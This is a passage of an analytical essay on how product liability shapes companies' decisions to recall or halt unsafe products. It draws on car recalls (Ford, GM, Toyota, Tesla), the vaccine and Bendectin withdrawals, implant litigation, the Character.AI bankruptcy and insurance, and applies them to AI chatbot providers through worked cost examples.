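| NHTSA penalty for reporting the defect late | $35 million |

These payments total about $2.1 billion, and about 40 percent of that went to people hurt in crashes and their families. The recall attracted thousands of claims, as the announcement effect predicts, but the fund rejected nine in ten of them. GM could have avoided the largest single payment, which was for concealing the defect, by recalling the cars sooner.

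### Toyota and unintended acceleration

Toyota faced separate accusations that floor mats and pedals, and that software, made its cars speed up on their own. It recalled cars over the mats and pedals but never over the alleged software defect.

In August 2009 a runaway Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three of his relatives. Broadcasters played the emergency call one of them had made from the car. Toyota had recalled some floor mats in 2007 because they could trap the accelerator pedal. In autumn 2009 it extended that recall to about four million vehicles. In January 2010 it recalled another 2.3 million because the pedal itself could stick, and stopped selling eight models.

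In a 2014 agreement with federal prosecutors, Toyota admitted that in October 2009 it had cancelled a planned redesign of the sticking pedals for American cars and told employees not to put anything about the cancellation in writing. It was apparently trying to keep NHTSA from learning of the problem. This is the clearest example in the four cases of a company holding back a fix because the fix might reveal the defect. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to resolve the criminal case.

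The software case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, arose from a 2007 crash in Oklahoma. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped up as she left a highway. It left long skid marks and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' lawyers blamed the software that controlled the throttle, which regulates the engine's power.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who studied Toyota's source code, testified that one part of the program controlled the throttle and also ran several of the safety checks. If a memory error stopped that part, the throttle could stay open and the remaining checks might not close it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University criticised the quality of the code, which contained more than 10,000 global variables. Many parts of a program can change a global variable, so engineers find it hard to predict how an error will spread.

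Neither expert could prove that this had happened in Bookout's car, because the fault would have left no record. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's electronics reported in 2011 that they found no cause of dangerous acceleration but couldn't rule one out. Barr testified that NASA had received wrong information about how the memory was protected. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

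The *Bookout* verdict made Toyota more willing to pay past victims. The company began talks to settle hundreds of remaining suits, even though a Los Angeles jury had cleared it in another acceleration case two weeks earlier. But the verdict didn't lead Toyota to recall the cars and repair the software. Toyota maintained that the software was sound, and a recall would have undercut that position in every remaining suit.

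### Tesla's Autopilot

In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, examined a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. It recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads the systems weren't designed for, and monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, after NHTSA had investigated it for more than two years.

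The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla* happened between those dates, in April 2019. George McGee was driving at about 62 miles per hour when he bent down to look for his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). His Tesla went through an intersection and hit a parked car that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside.

Tesla had done better in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the driver had been drinking and the jury didn't blame the company. The victims in *Benavides* weren't in the car, so Tesla couldn't blame them for misusing it.

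The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three safeguards:

- a restriction to keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible for the crash. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The company had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

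Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written jointly with other business groups, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features. It also warns that companies will stop adding safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

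The argument about McGee's foot is serious because it casts doubt on whether braking technology would have helped. The warning about innovation is less convincing when applied to restricting where drivers could use Autopilot. By 2019, GM already sold a driver assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla could have offered Autopilot on suitable highways and disabled it elsewhere, and an AI company might choose a similarly narrow halt.

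The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned. If it stands, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, which would bring the total to about $170 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages in a suit over another fatal Tesla crash in 2019 because the driver's widow hadn't shown that Tesla likely knew its self-driving feature would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). A company that sees both results can't easily predict how much it will cost to keep a system in use.

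Tesla made its main changes to the software before the verdict. In 2021 it began using cameras inside some cars to monitor drivers, and in the 2023 recall it added more warnings. The clearest change since the verdict has been in marketing. California's motor vehicle agency threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state because it considered the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there and avoided the suspension in February 2026. After losing *Benavides*, Tesla also settled other suits, including one in September 2026 over another death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

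### What came just before each recall

| Company | Early warning | Recall | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Reports of fires, 1973 | June 1978 | A jury verdict and a finding by NHTSA |
| GM | Reports of stalling, about 2004 | February 2014 | A victim's lawyer discovered the changed switch |
| Toyota (floor mats) | Reports of trapped pedals, 2007 | Autumn 2009 | A widely reported fatal crash |
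| Tesla | Safety board's recommendations, 2017 | December 2023 | An NHTSA investigation |

Only Ford's recall followed a verdict about the same defect. Fear of future verdicts may have influenced the other recalls, but GM delayed its recall even after receiving warnings about punitive damages.

In each case, outsiders had learned a good deal about the danger before the company acted. This fits the theory of the announcement effect. Once victims and their lawyers know about a defect, they learn little from a recall, so the recall adds less to what the company must pay for past harm. In the worked example, the chatbot company halts if the announcement effect disappears.

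A simpler explanation for the timing is that publicity attracts regulators, and a company that expects to be ordered to recall its cars may as well do so voluntarily. Ford, Toyota and Tesla were all under pressure from NHTSA when they acted. The GM case best supports the idea that lawsuits influence recalls, but the evidence a lawyer uncovered mattered there, rather than the damages GM had to pay.

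### Studies of car recalls

According to Spier's summary of a 2002 study by Rupp and Taylor, manufacturers started about 80 percent of car recalls and the government started about 20 percent. Manufacturers were more likely to start the cheaper recalls, while the government was more likely to start the larger ones.

This suggests that carmakers resist expensive recalls, but it doesn't show that liability is the reason. Repairing more cars costs more even if nobody sues. NHTSA may also concentrate on defects that affect many cars. Manufacturers may formally start some recalls after months of pressure from the regulator, so 80 percent probably overstates how many are truly voluntary.

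In 1985 Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost much more from drug and car recalls than the recalls directly cost, and that rivals' share prices fell too. Managers who expect such losses have a reason to delay recalls. But when Hoffer and colleagues corrected the car recall data in 1988, they found little evidence of significant losses. The 1985 study is therefore weak evidence that investors punish carmakers for recalls.

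The evidence that investors care about lawsuits is better. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability suits and found that companies' share prices fell significantly after awards against them, and also fell when newspapers reported that a suit was pending. Managers may therefore fear a recall that is likely to prompt suits, even if an ordinary recall does little to the share price. Customers also react to recalls. A 1987 study by Hartman, which Spier also cites, found that recalls reduced the resale prices of the affected models but not of other models.

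None of these studies separates the effect of lawsuits from that of regulators. The nearest attempt may be John Graham's 1991 set of case studies. Graham, a specialist in risk policy, concluded that liability had sometimes sped up car safety improvements, but that regulation, consumer demand and engineers' professional standards would probably have produced them anyway. Case studies can't show for certain what would have happened without lawsuits. Comparing states wouldn't help much either, since carmakers recall cars nationwide.

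### What carries over to AI companies

The biggest difference between carmakers and chatbot companies is that NHTSA could order Ford to recall the Pinto, while most chatbot companies face no American agency with that power. In Ford's position in 1978, a chatbot company would have faced the bad publicity and the verdict, but not the regulator's finding of a defect or the recall order that was due to follow. It might have paid the victims without changing the product, as Toyota did after *Bookout*.

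A company with no regulator also risks less by concealing a defect. GM's largest payment settled a criminal case that rested partly on its failure to tell NHTSA about the defect. An AI company with no duty to report defects to a regulator can't commit that offence, though it could still face a fraud case if it lied to its customers, as Toyota did.

An AI company can, however, act faster than a carmaker once it decides to. The Indiana girls died two months after Ford announced the Pinto recall, in a car that Ford hadn't yet repaired. If Ford could have fixed the Pinto the way OpenAI can change ChatGPT, every car would have been safer the same day. An AI company would also avoid most of the expense of repairs, which may explain much of what Rupp and Taylor found, so that expense would be a poor excuse for delaying as long as carmakers have.

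Outsiders may find it harder to discover what an AI company has changed than what a carmaker has changed. The engineer in the Melton case could compare an old switch with a new one because both existed. When the provider of a hosted chatbot replaces a model, nobody outside the company can examine the old one unless the company keeps it and a court orders access. Quietly replacing the model would protect current users better than GM's new switch protected Cobalt owners, but it could remove evidence that past victims need.

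Barr's work on the Camry is only a partial guide to AI cases. He could read Toyota's code and trace how one failure might lead to another. An expert can't read a language model that way, but can rerun conversations with it and count the harmful replies. That may be stronger evidence than Barr had, since he couldn't recreate the conditions inside Bookout's car when it sped up.

GM's internal failures could happen at an AI company in much the same way. Support staff hear from users' relatives, engineers see test results and lawyers see claims, and each group may think the problem is minor. A chatbot company could search its conversations and connect these reports within days, whereas GM had to wait for crashes and police reports. But the company has to be willing to search, and a legal department that discourages written records would give its engineers the same reason GM's engineers had to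 avoid looking.

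## The costs of halting and the risk of halting too much

A carmaker normally returns a recalled car repaired, but an AI company that halts a system may take away something its customers use every hour, and some of them may want compensation. The worked example has so far left out the cost of this disruption and the possibility that lawsuits push a company to withdraw a system that does far more good than harm.

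### Who could claim for a halt

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The provider finds that strangers can trick the agent into revealing customers' addresses, and disables it overnight. The shop loses $2 million in sales over the following week. The shop has probably accepted terms that let the provider suspend the service for safety or security reasons, so the halt may not breach the contract. Even if it does, such contracts usually cap what the provider owes, often at a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses such as lost sales.

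The shop generally can't get around the contract by suing in tort, because the economic loss rule usually limits a business to its contract when it has lost only money, without any injury or damage to other property. The rule also blocks most claims by people who have no contract with the provider, such as a courier who had fewer of the shop's parcels to deliver.

Delta Air Lines faced both obstacles after July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Delta cancelled thousands of flights and put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company owed less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The companies' contract limited liability and excluded consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.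 Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe applied the economic loss rule to most of Delta's claims, reasoning that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

Ellerbe did let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Delta alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error to CrowdStrike, Gizmodo reports. An AI provider that deliberately stops a dangerous system is easier to defend than a company that causes an outage by accident. But the provider could face a similar claim if it acted recklessly, for instance by switching off a model without checking whether hospitals were using it in emergencies.

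The provider has less protection if a halt physically injures someone. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to move scans that may show a brain haemorrhage to the front of the queue. The provider switches it off at 3 a.m. without notice, and a patient suffers brain damage after their scan waits six hours. The patient never agreed to the provider's contract, so its liability limits don't bind them, and the economic loss rule doesn't bar claims for physical injury. The provider would argue that the hospital should have had a backup, and a court might put most of the blame on the hospital. But American courts sometimes hold people liable for taking on a protective task and then carelessly abandoning it. A few hours' notice would have made the halt much easier to defend.

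People attached to a companion chatbot may suffer more from a halt than the shop does, but their legal claims are weaker. They can probably get a refund for the unused part of a subscription. Courts restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm, so grief like some users felt when OpenAI retired GPT-4o would rarely lead to damages. A family might have a better case if the company gave no warning before cutting off a user it knew was suicidal. They would still have to show that the halt, rather than the user's illness or earlier conversations with the chatbot, caused the injury.

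A provider that halts a system therefore probably owes its customers much less than they lose. This makes halting cheaper for the provider but also gives it less reason to build a system that won't need halting. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) shows that a company with market power may disclaim liability and spend too little on safety, even if buyers can see how safe the product is. The harm in the paper's model can include the loss of a product that stops working.

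For example, suppose half of a provider's customers are light users and half are heavy users. A more reliable design would be worth $10 a year to each light user and $100 to each heavy user, and would cost $30 per customer. The design is worth $55 per customer on average, so the provider should build it. But if the provider charges everyone the same price and wants to keep the light users, it can raise the price by only $10, so it doesn't build it. If it had to compensate customers for failures, the design would save it $55 per customer. Hua and Spier conclude that the law may need to limit disclaimers. But if those limits made an AI provider pay for every interruption, it would be slower to stop a dangerous system.

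### Adding the cost of disruption

When punitive damages applied only to later harm, the company in the worked example halted because doing so saved it $100 million (the avoided claims minus the announcement effect), which was more than the $40 million profit it gave up. Now suppose a sudden halt also costs the company $12 million in refunds and compensation and $58 million in future profits from customers who leave for good. Halting would then cost $110 million in total and still save only $100 million, so the company continues.

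A halt would still benefit society if the disruption costs users less than $20 million, because it prevents an expected $60 million of harm and gives up $40 million of benefits. The company loses $58 million from customers leaving, but society loses little if other companies serve those customers equally well.

A staged halt, in which the company restricts only part of the system or stops it gradually, might cost $30 million instead of $70 million. If it removes the same danger, the company gives up $70 million to gain $100 million, so it halts.

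### Stopping in stages

The chatbot company could begin by excluding users under 18 or limiting use by people who talk to the chatbot for hours every night. Business customers would hardly notice. But the company has to know which users are in danger, and a 15-year-old who lied about his age would still be at risk.

An AI company could also return everyone to an earlier model. Nobody would lose the service, but software that businesses have adapted to the newer model may stop working properly. The earlier model may also be easier to defend in court. Viscusi asked a sample of state judges which of two drugs a company should sell. The old drug had a well-established 1 in 100,000 risk of killing the patient. The best estimate of the new drug's risk was 1 in 150,000, but it could have been anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. Despite the old drug's higher estimated risk, 57 percent of the judges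 chose it, explaining that companies attract less blame for well-known hazards. An AI company might therefore prefer a model with familiar faults even if a newer one would probably hurt fewer people.

If the danger comes from a single tool, the company can disable that tool. The online shop's agent could keep answering questions about delivery times after losing access to customers' addresses. The provider could also stop accepting new customers immediately and give a hospital two weeks to arrange a replacement.

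Staged halts often leave some of the danger in place but can preserve some of the profit. In the example, completely ending the danger avoids $180 million in future claims, and the announcement effect is $80 million.

| Step | Avoided claims minus announcement effect | Lost profit and other costs | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sudden full halt | $100 million | $110 million | Continue |
| Staged halt that ends the danger | $100 million | $70 million | Halt |
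| Staged halt that removes 80% of the danger | $64 million | $70 million | Continue |
| The same, but the company keeps half its profit | $64 million | $50 million | Halt |

The table probably rates staged halts too low. A staged halt is less conspicuous, so it may prompt fewer claims for past harm, though people injured after the first stage can still use that stage as evidence.

### Vaccine makers leave the market

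Critics of product liability worry more about companies that stop too readily. Their best-known example is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which many parents blamed for their children's disabilities. Manufacturers faced nine product liability suits over it between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales in damages. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

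In 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme in which injured people first claim from a federal fund, without having to prove that the vaccine was defective. They also don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time. A tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease prevented pays for the scheme, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that administers it. The fund pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. HRSA (2026) reports that by August 2026, 13,310 of the 26,670 claims decided had qualified for compensation, and the fund had paid about $5.6 billion in total.

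Manufacturers received legal protection in return. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of her vaccination in 1992. Her parents failed to win compensation from the fund and sued over the vaccine's design. The Supreme Court held that the 1986 law barred their claim, reasoning that manufacturers would be unlikely to return to the market if they had to help fund compensation and could still be sued over the design.

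Vaccines are an unusually strong case for such protection. Vaccinating a child also protects other children, but the manufacturer earns money only from selling the dose. Its profit can therefore be far smaller than the vaccine's value to the public, and the manufacturer may leave the market when almost everyone else wants it to stay.

### Bendectin

Bendectin was a pill for nausea in pregnancy that the FDA approved in 1956. Brent (1995), in *Bendectin*, estimates that 10 to 30 percent of pregnant women in the United States took it in the 1970s, and that about 30 million pregnancies were exposed in total. Hundreds of families sued over birth defects. Even if the drug were harmless, about 10,000 babies in 30 million pregnancies would have limb defects and 240,000 would have heart defects.

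The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling Bendectin on 9 June 1983. It blamed bad publicity and the burden of litigation, and denied that the evidence showed the drug caused birth defects. The FDA accepted that explanation in its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999), after reviewing later studies and reports of side effects. Brent had testified for the defence in four of the suits, so he wasn't neutral, but the data he cites are hard to dismiss. An analysis of 27 studies by other researchers found no increase in birth defects among babies exposed to Bendectin, and the defects that plaintiffs blamed on it didn't become rarer after sales stopped.

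The withdrawal hurt pregnant women. Hospital admissions for the most severe form of pregnancy sickness doubled, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports that admissions tripled between 1983 and 1988, with no such trend in Canada, where the drug stayed on sale. The FDA approved an identical pill, Diclegis, in April 2013. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013) calls the original scare a "false alarm".

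The same problem of coincidence arises with a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users, because some of them will become ill for unrelated reasons. Transcripts may help courts distinguish the illnesses the chatbot caused from those it didn't, which the Bendectin families' medical records couldn't do. But an alarming transcript can also persuade a jury that the chatbot caused an illness that was already developing.

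### Liability and new medical devices

The vaccine and Bendectin cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often liability removes useful products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo looked for broader evidence in medical devices, and found in a 2017 study that companies patented fewer devices after states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who face less liability may have less reason to pay for devices that prevent injuries.

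Their study of medical implants found the opposite effect. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants caused widespread problems, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Big suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers in general. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for other kinds of implant with patents for devices that aren't implants. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, not counting any benefit from having fewer dangerous implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they didn't design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

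Galasso and Luo think AI could have a similar problem, because the harms are hard to predict and many companies building on general-purpose technology are small. A large model provider might earn very little from start-ups that offer medical advice, but be the only party worth suing when one of them gives harmful advice. It could then cut them all off, including the careful ones.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 large device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of suits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its other products weren't affected, its patenting didn't slow, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the suits ended. Devices introduced during and after litigation were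 safer than earlier ones.

These results suggest that lawsuits mostly delay new devices rather than eliminate them. The delay may itself be a safety problem. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies wait because plaintiffs could use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective, a worry they heard from people in the industry. If AI companies reacted the same way, they might keep an unsafe model running through years of litigation instead of replacing it. The parallel is imperfect because device makers, unlike chatbot companies, need regulatory approval for new products.

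### Which mistake is likelier

Merck withdrew Vioxx and Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin, but the public knew much less about Vioxx's possible harm than about the accusations against Bendectin. Announcing Bendectin's withdrawal therefore probably had little effect, while continued sales would have kept adding plaintiffs. A company in Merrell Dow's position may stop selling its product even if the product is safe.

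Suppose a chatbot harms nobody, earns $40 million a year and gives its users $300 million a year in benefits beyond what they pay. If legal fees and verdicts that wrongly blame the chatbot for new illnesses cost the company $60 million a year, closing it saves the company $20 million a year but deprives users of the $300 million in benefits. If the chatbot were instead causing harm that nobody had yet traced to it, the company would be more likely to wait too long to close it.

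The same company can halt too much in one area and too little in another. Families have already sued OpenAI over suicides, so restricting conversations about suicide would reveal little that isn't already known, and the company may restrict them more than is good for users who need to talk. OpenAI would have less reason to address a harm that few users would trace to ChatGPT, such as a slow withdrawal from friends. It is unlikely to close a service that earns billions, and more likely to drop something useful that earns little, as the polymer suppliers did.

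### Losing customers to a rival

Most of the $70 million in the example comes from customers who leave for good. A company may therefore argue that if it halts first, less careful rivals will take its customers and nobody will be safer. The usual reply is that rivals face the same liability, so they would take on the claims along with the customers.

Whether that reply works depends on how much of the harm rivals expect to pay for. Suppose each user brings in $10 a year before liability and suffers $15 of harm on average. If a rival pays for all the harm, it loses $5 on each new user and has no reason to attract more. If only a quarter of victims sue and win, its expected liability is $3.75 and it gains $6.25 per user. Liability is least likely to restrain rivals when victims seldom trace their injuries to a chatbot. Rivals also collect subscriptions immediately, while lawsuits may take years.

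If the rival's chatbot doesn't have the fault, customers who switch to it are safer, and the first company deserves to lose them. If it does have the fault, the halt prevents much less harm than the first company would estimate from its own figures, though it may also alert the rival's victims. Galasso and Luo found that companies that hadn't been sued also introduced fewer products in a category under litigation, which suggests that litigation can affect a whole market. They cite one study in which companies innovated more after a rival's recall, and another in which drug companies started fewer projects after a rival withdrew a drug.

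A company that halts its system over a fault it believes its rivals share could warn customers that the alternatives may be unsafe too. But to be convincing, it would have to describe the fault in detail, and people its system had already harmed could use that description to sue it.

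## Companies that cannot pay and disasters that no one can sue over

The worked example assumes that the chatbot company can pay whatever it owes. Many AI companies couldn't pay for hundreds of serious injuries, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. In both situations, liability encourages a halt less than the size of the harm would suggest.

### When the company has nothing more to lose

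A company is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out that such a company ignores any liability beyond what it owns. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) applies his argument to start-ups that sell automated legal advice. A small company can serve thousands of users cheaply, so one systematic error could cause far more damage than the company could pay for.

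Suppose the company in the worked example has $100 million in assets and no insurance. Its system still has a 30 percent chance of being defective, with $400 million of past harm, $200 million of future harm and a $40 million profit from continuing. To leave out the announcement effect, assume that the company owes for all the harm if the system is defective and nothing if it isn't, whether or not it halts. A rich company would halt, because that avoids $60 million in expected claims and gives up only $40 million in profit.

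If the small company halts, it has a 70 percent chance of keeping its $100 million and a 30 percent chance of losing everything, so it expects to keep $70 million. If it continues, it has $140 million by the end of the year and the same 30 percent chance of losing everything, so it expects to keep $98 million. It therefore continues. A defective system bankrupts the company either way, so the future harm doesn't affect the choice, and wouldn't even if it were $2 billion.

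| Assets | Expected to keep after halting | Expected to keep after continuing | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $100 million | $70 million | $98 million | Continue |
| $400 million | $280 million | $308 million | Continue |
| $500 million | $380 million | $378 million | Halt |
| $600 million | $480 million | $460 million | Halt |

Liability makes the company halt only if it has at least about $493 million. A company that could pay for all the past harm may still continue, because it couldn't also pay for much of the future harm.

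If the $100 million company had done no harm yet, it would halt, because it would keep $100 million by halting and expect to keep $98 million by continuing. Less than $7 million of past harm would reverse that decision, so liability stops influencing a small company after a small amount of harm.

Heavier damages can make this worse. If courts tripled damages for all the harm, the company with $600 million and a defective system would owe $1.2 billion for past harm alone, and would go bankrupt whether it halted or continued. It would expect to keep $420 million by halting and $448 million by continuing. It would therefore continue, even without an announcement effect, though it would have halted if damages weren't tripled.

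These figures cover only the company's own money. Executives also have reputations to protect and can be sued themselves. Megan Garcia, for example, sued Character.AI's founders as well as the company. A founder who could personally owe damages, or who hopes to raise money for another start-up, has more to lose than the table shows.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it over teenagers who killed or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

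The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's reporting for the finances, says that computing alone cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It could hardly have survived losses that large even if nobody had sued.

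Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims held by Character.AI for $20 million. Both sales need a judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney pays in cash, the two sales would raise about $45 million in cash, less than the company's debts.

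The families can't count on much of that money. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, and people with injury claims share what is left with other ordinary creditors. If $10 million remained for $100 million of ordinary claims, for example, each claimant would receive 10% of what they were owed. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the company will treat the lawsuits, so it isn't clear what the families will recover. They may recover more if the company had liability insurance or if they can also sue a richer defendant, as Garcia did when she named Google.

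The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally doesn't have to pay for injuries that happened before the sale. This is bad for past victims, but it could make the buyer more willing to halt an unsafe system. The buyer wouldn't have to worry about the announcement effect because it isn't liable for past harm, and it would lose its whole investment if new injuries bankrupted it.

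That protection has limits. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the new General Motors couldn't use a similar sale order to block claims over the ignition switch, because the old company hadn't told the cars' owners about the defect before the sale. Someone who doesn't yet know that a Character.AI chatbot harmed them might make the same argument. If courts accepted it, the buyer would again have a reason to keep quiet about old faults.

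The chatbots also stayed online during the bankruptcy while the company looked for a buyer. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep running them, although it won't receive the accounts of users under 18. Courts usually give priority to people injured by a business while it operates in bankruptcy over people it injured earlier, so a bankrupt company has some incentive to be careful. But its managers are also trying to sell a working service, and halting it could drive buyers away.

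Liability should have much more influence on whether the largest developers halt unsafe systems, because they can pay larger judgments. Meta and Google could pay a judgment that would bankrupt Character.AI many times over. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised money from investors, although a company that depends on investors can pay only while they keep investing. A rich company can also limit its liability by putting a risky product in a separate subsidiary with few assets. Courts usually respect that separation unless the parent has abused it or was itself at fault.

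### When jurors share out the blame

A victim of an insolvent company may be able to collect from someone else who was partly at fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so the victim bears the share of any defendant that has no money. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. States use different versions of these rules.

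In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as mock jurors in cases involving an AI system. The four cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data, and each participant judged two of them. They first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

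About 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 73 percent of these judgments, some of that blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system. This is partly because removing one party and scaling up the rest increases every remaining party's share. But in 27 percent of these judgments, the victim or the user received more blame than scaling up would explain.

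Three participants started with the same division in the manuscript case: 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system. The table shows what the company could have to pay for a $100,000 loss after each participant reassigned the AI's share.

| Final shares of victim, company and user | Company pays, proportionate liability | Company can be made to pay, joint and several liability |
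|---|---:|---:|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim can recover only what the company pays. Under joint and several liability, the company must also pay the share of damages for blame shifted to the user, but not the share for blame shifted to the victim.

Jurors who know about this rule might find a rich company slightly at fault just so that the victim gets paid. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues explained one of four such all-or-nothing rules to some participants and let them change their answers while a calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold that determines whether the money is paid, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only about proportional rules. No single rule had a clear effect, but together the four moved final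 verdicts 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI.

The experiment doesn't directly show how jurors treat an insolvent defendant, because the researchers never told participants who could pay. The participants also answered alone, without hearing lawyers or deliberating. A real jury that knew a start-up was bankrupt might be more tempted to find its rich partner at fault.

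When one defendant is insolvent, courts that reallocate its share usually divide it among the others in proportion to their fault. In one case the paper cites, two solvent defendants who were 10 and 40 percent at fault ended up paying 20 and 80 percent. If a start-up builds a dangerous chatbot on a large developer's model and a court finds both at fault, the developer may have to pay the start-up's share. This gives the developer a reason to cut off a start-up that won't shut its chatbot down. But the developer may also refuse to supply careful start-ups, as the polymer suppliers did with implant makers.

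### What insurance would change

Insurance can compensate victims when a company has too little money to pay them. Amir and colleagues propose that insurers monitor AI legal services, set thresholds for acceptable risk and charge less for systems that make fewer errors. A company with a more error-prone system would then pay higher premiums every year, whether or not it would have money left when victims sued.

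Whether this makes a company halt depends on the terms of the policy. Suppose the $100 million company has a policy that covers all the harm in the worked example, still without an announcement effect. The insurer expects to pay $120 million if the company halts and $180 million if it continues. If the insurer can charge an extra $60 million for continuing, the company halts, because continuing would earn it only $40 million. But if the company has already paid a fixed premium for the year, it continues and keeps the $40 million, and the insurer pays for the extra harm. The company then ignores future harm just as it did when it had no insurance.

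The insurer could instead reserve the right to require a halt, or to cancel the policy if the company refuses. In this example, it would demand a halt to save $60 million. But unless the company paid it for permission to continue, it would also demand a halt if the service earned $80 million, even though stopping would then cost more than it saved.

An insurer that covers past harm also has to worry about the announcement effect. If a halt raises the chance of paying for past harm from 30 to 50 percent, the insurer expects to pay $200 million after a halt and $180 million without one, so it prefers that the company continue. Liability policies commonly forbid the customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent, which could discourage a company from explaining frankly why it removed a feature.

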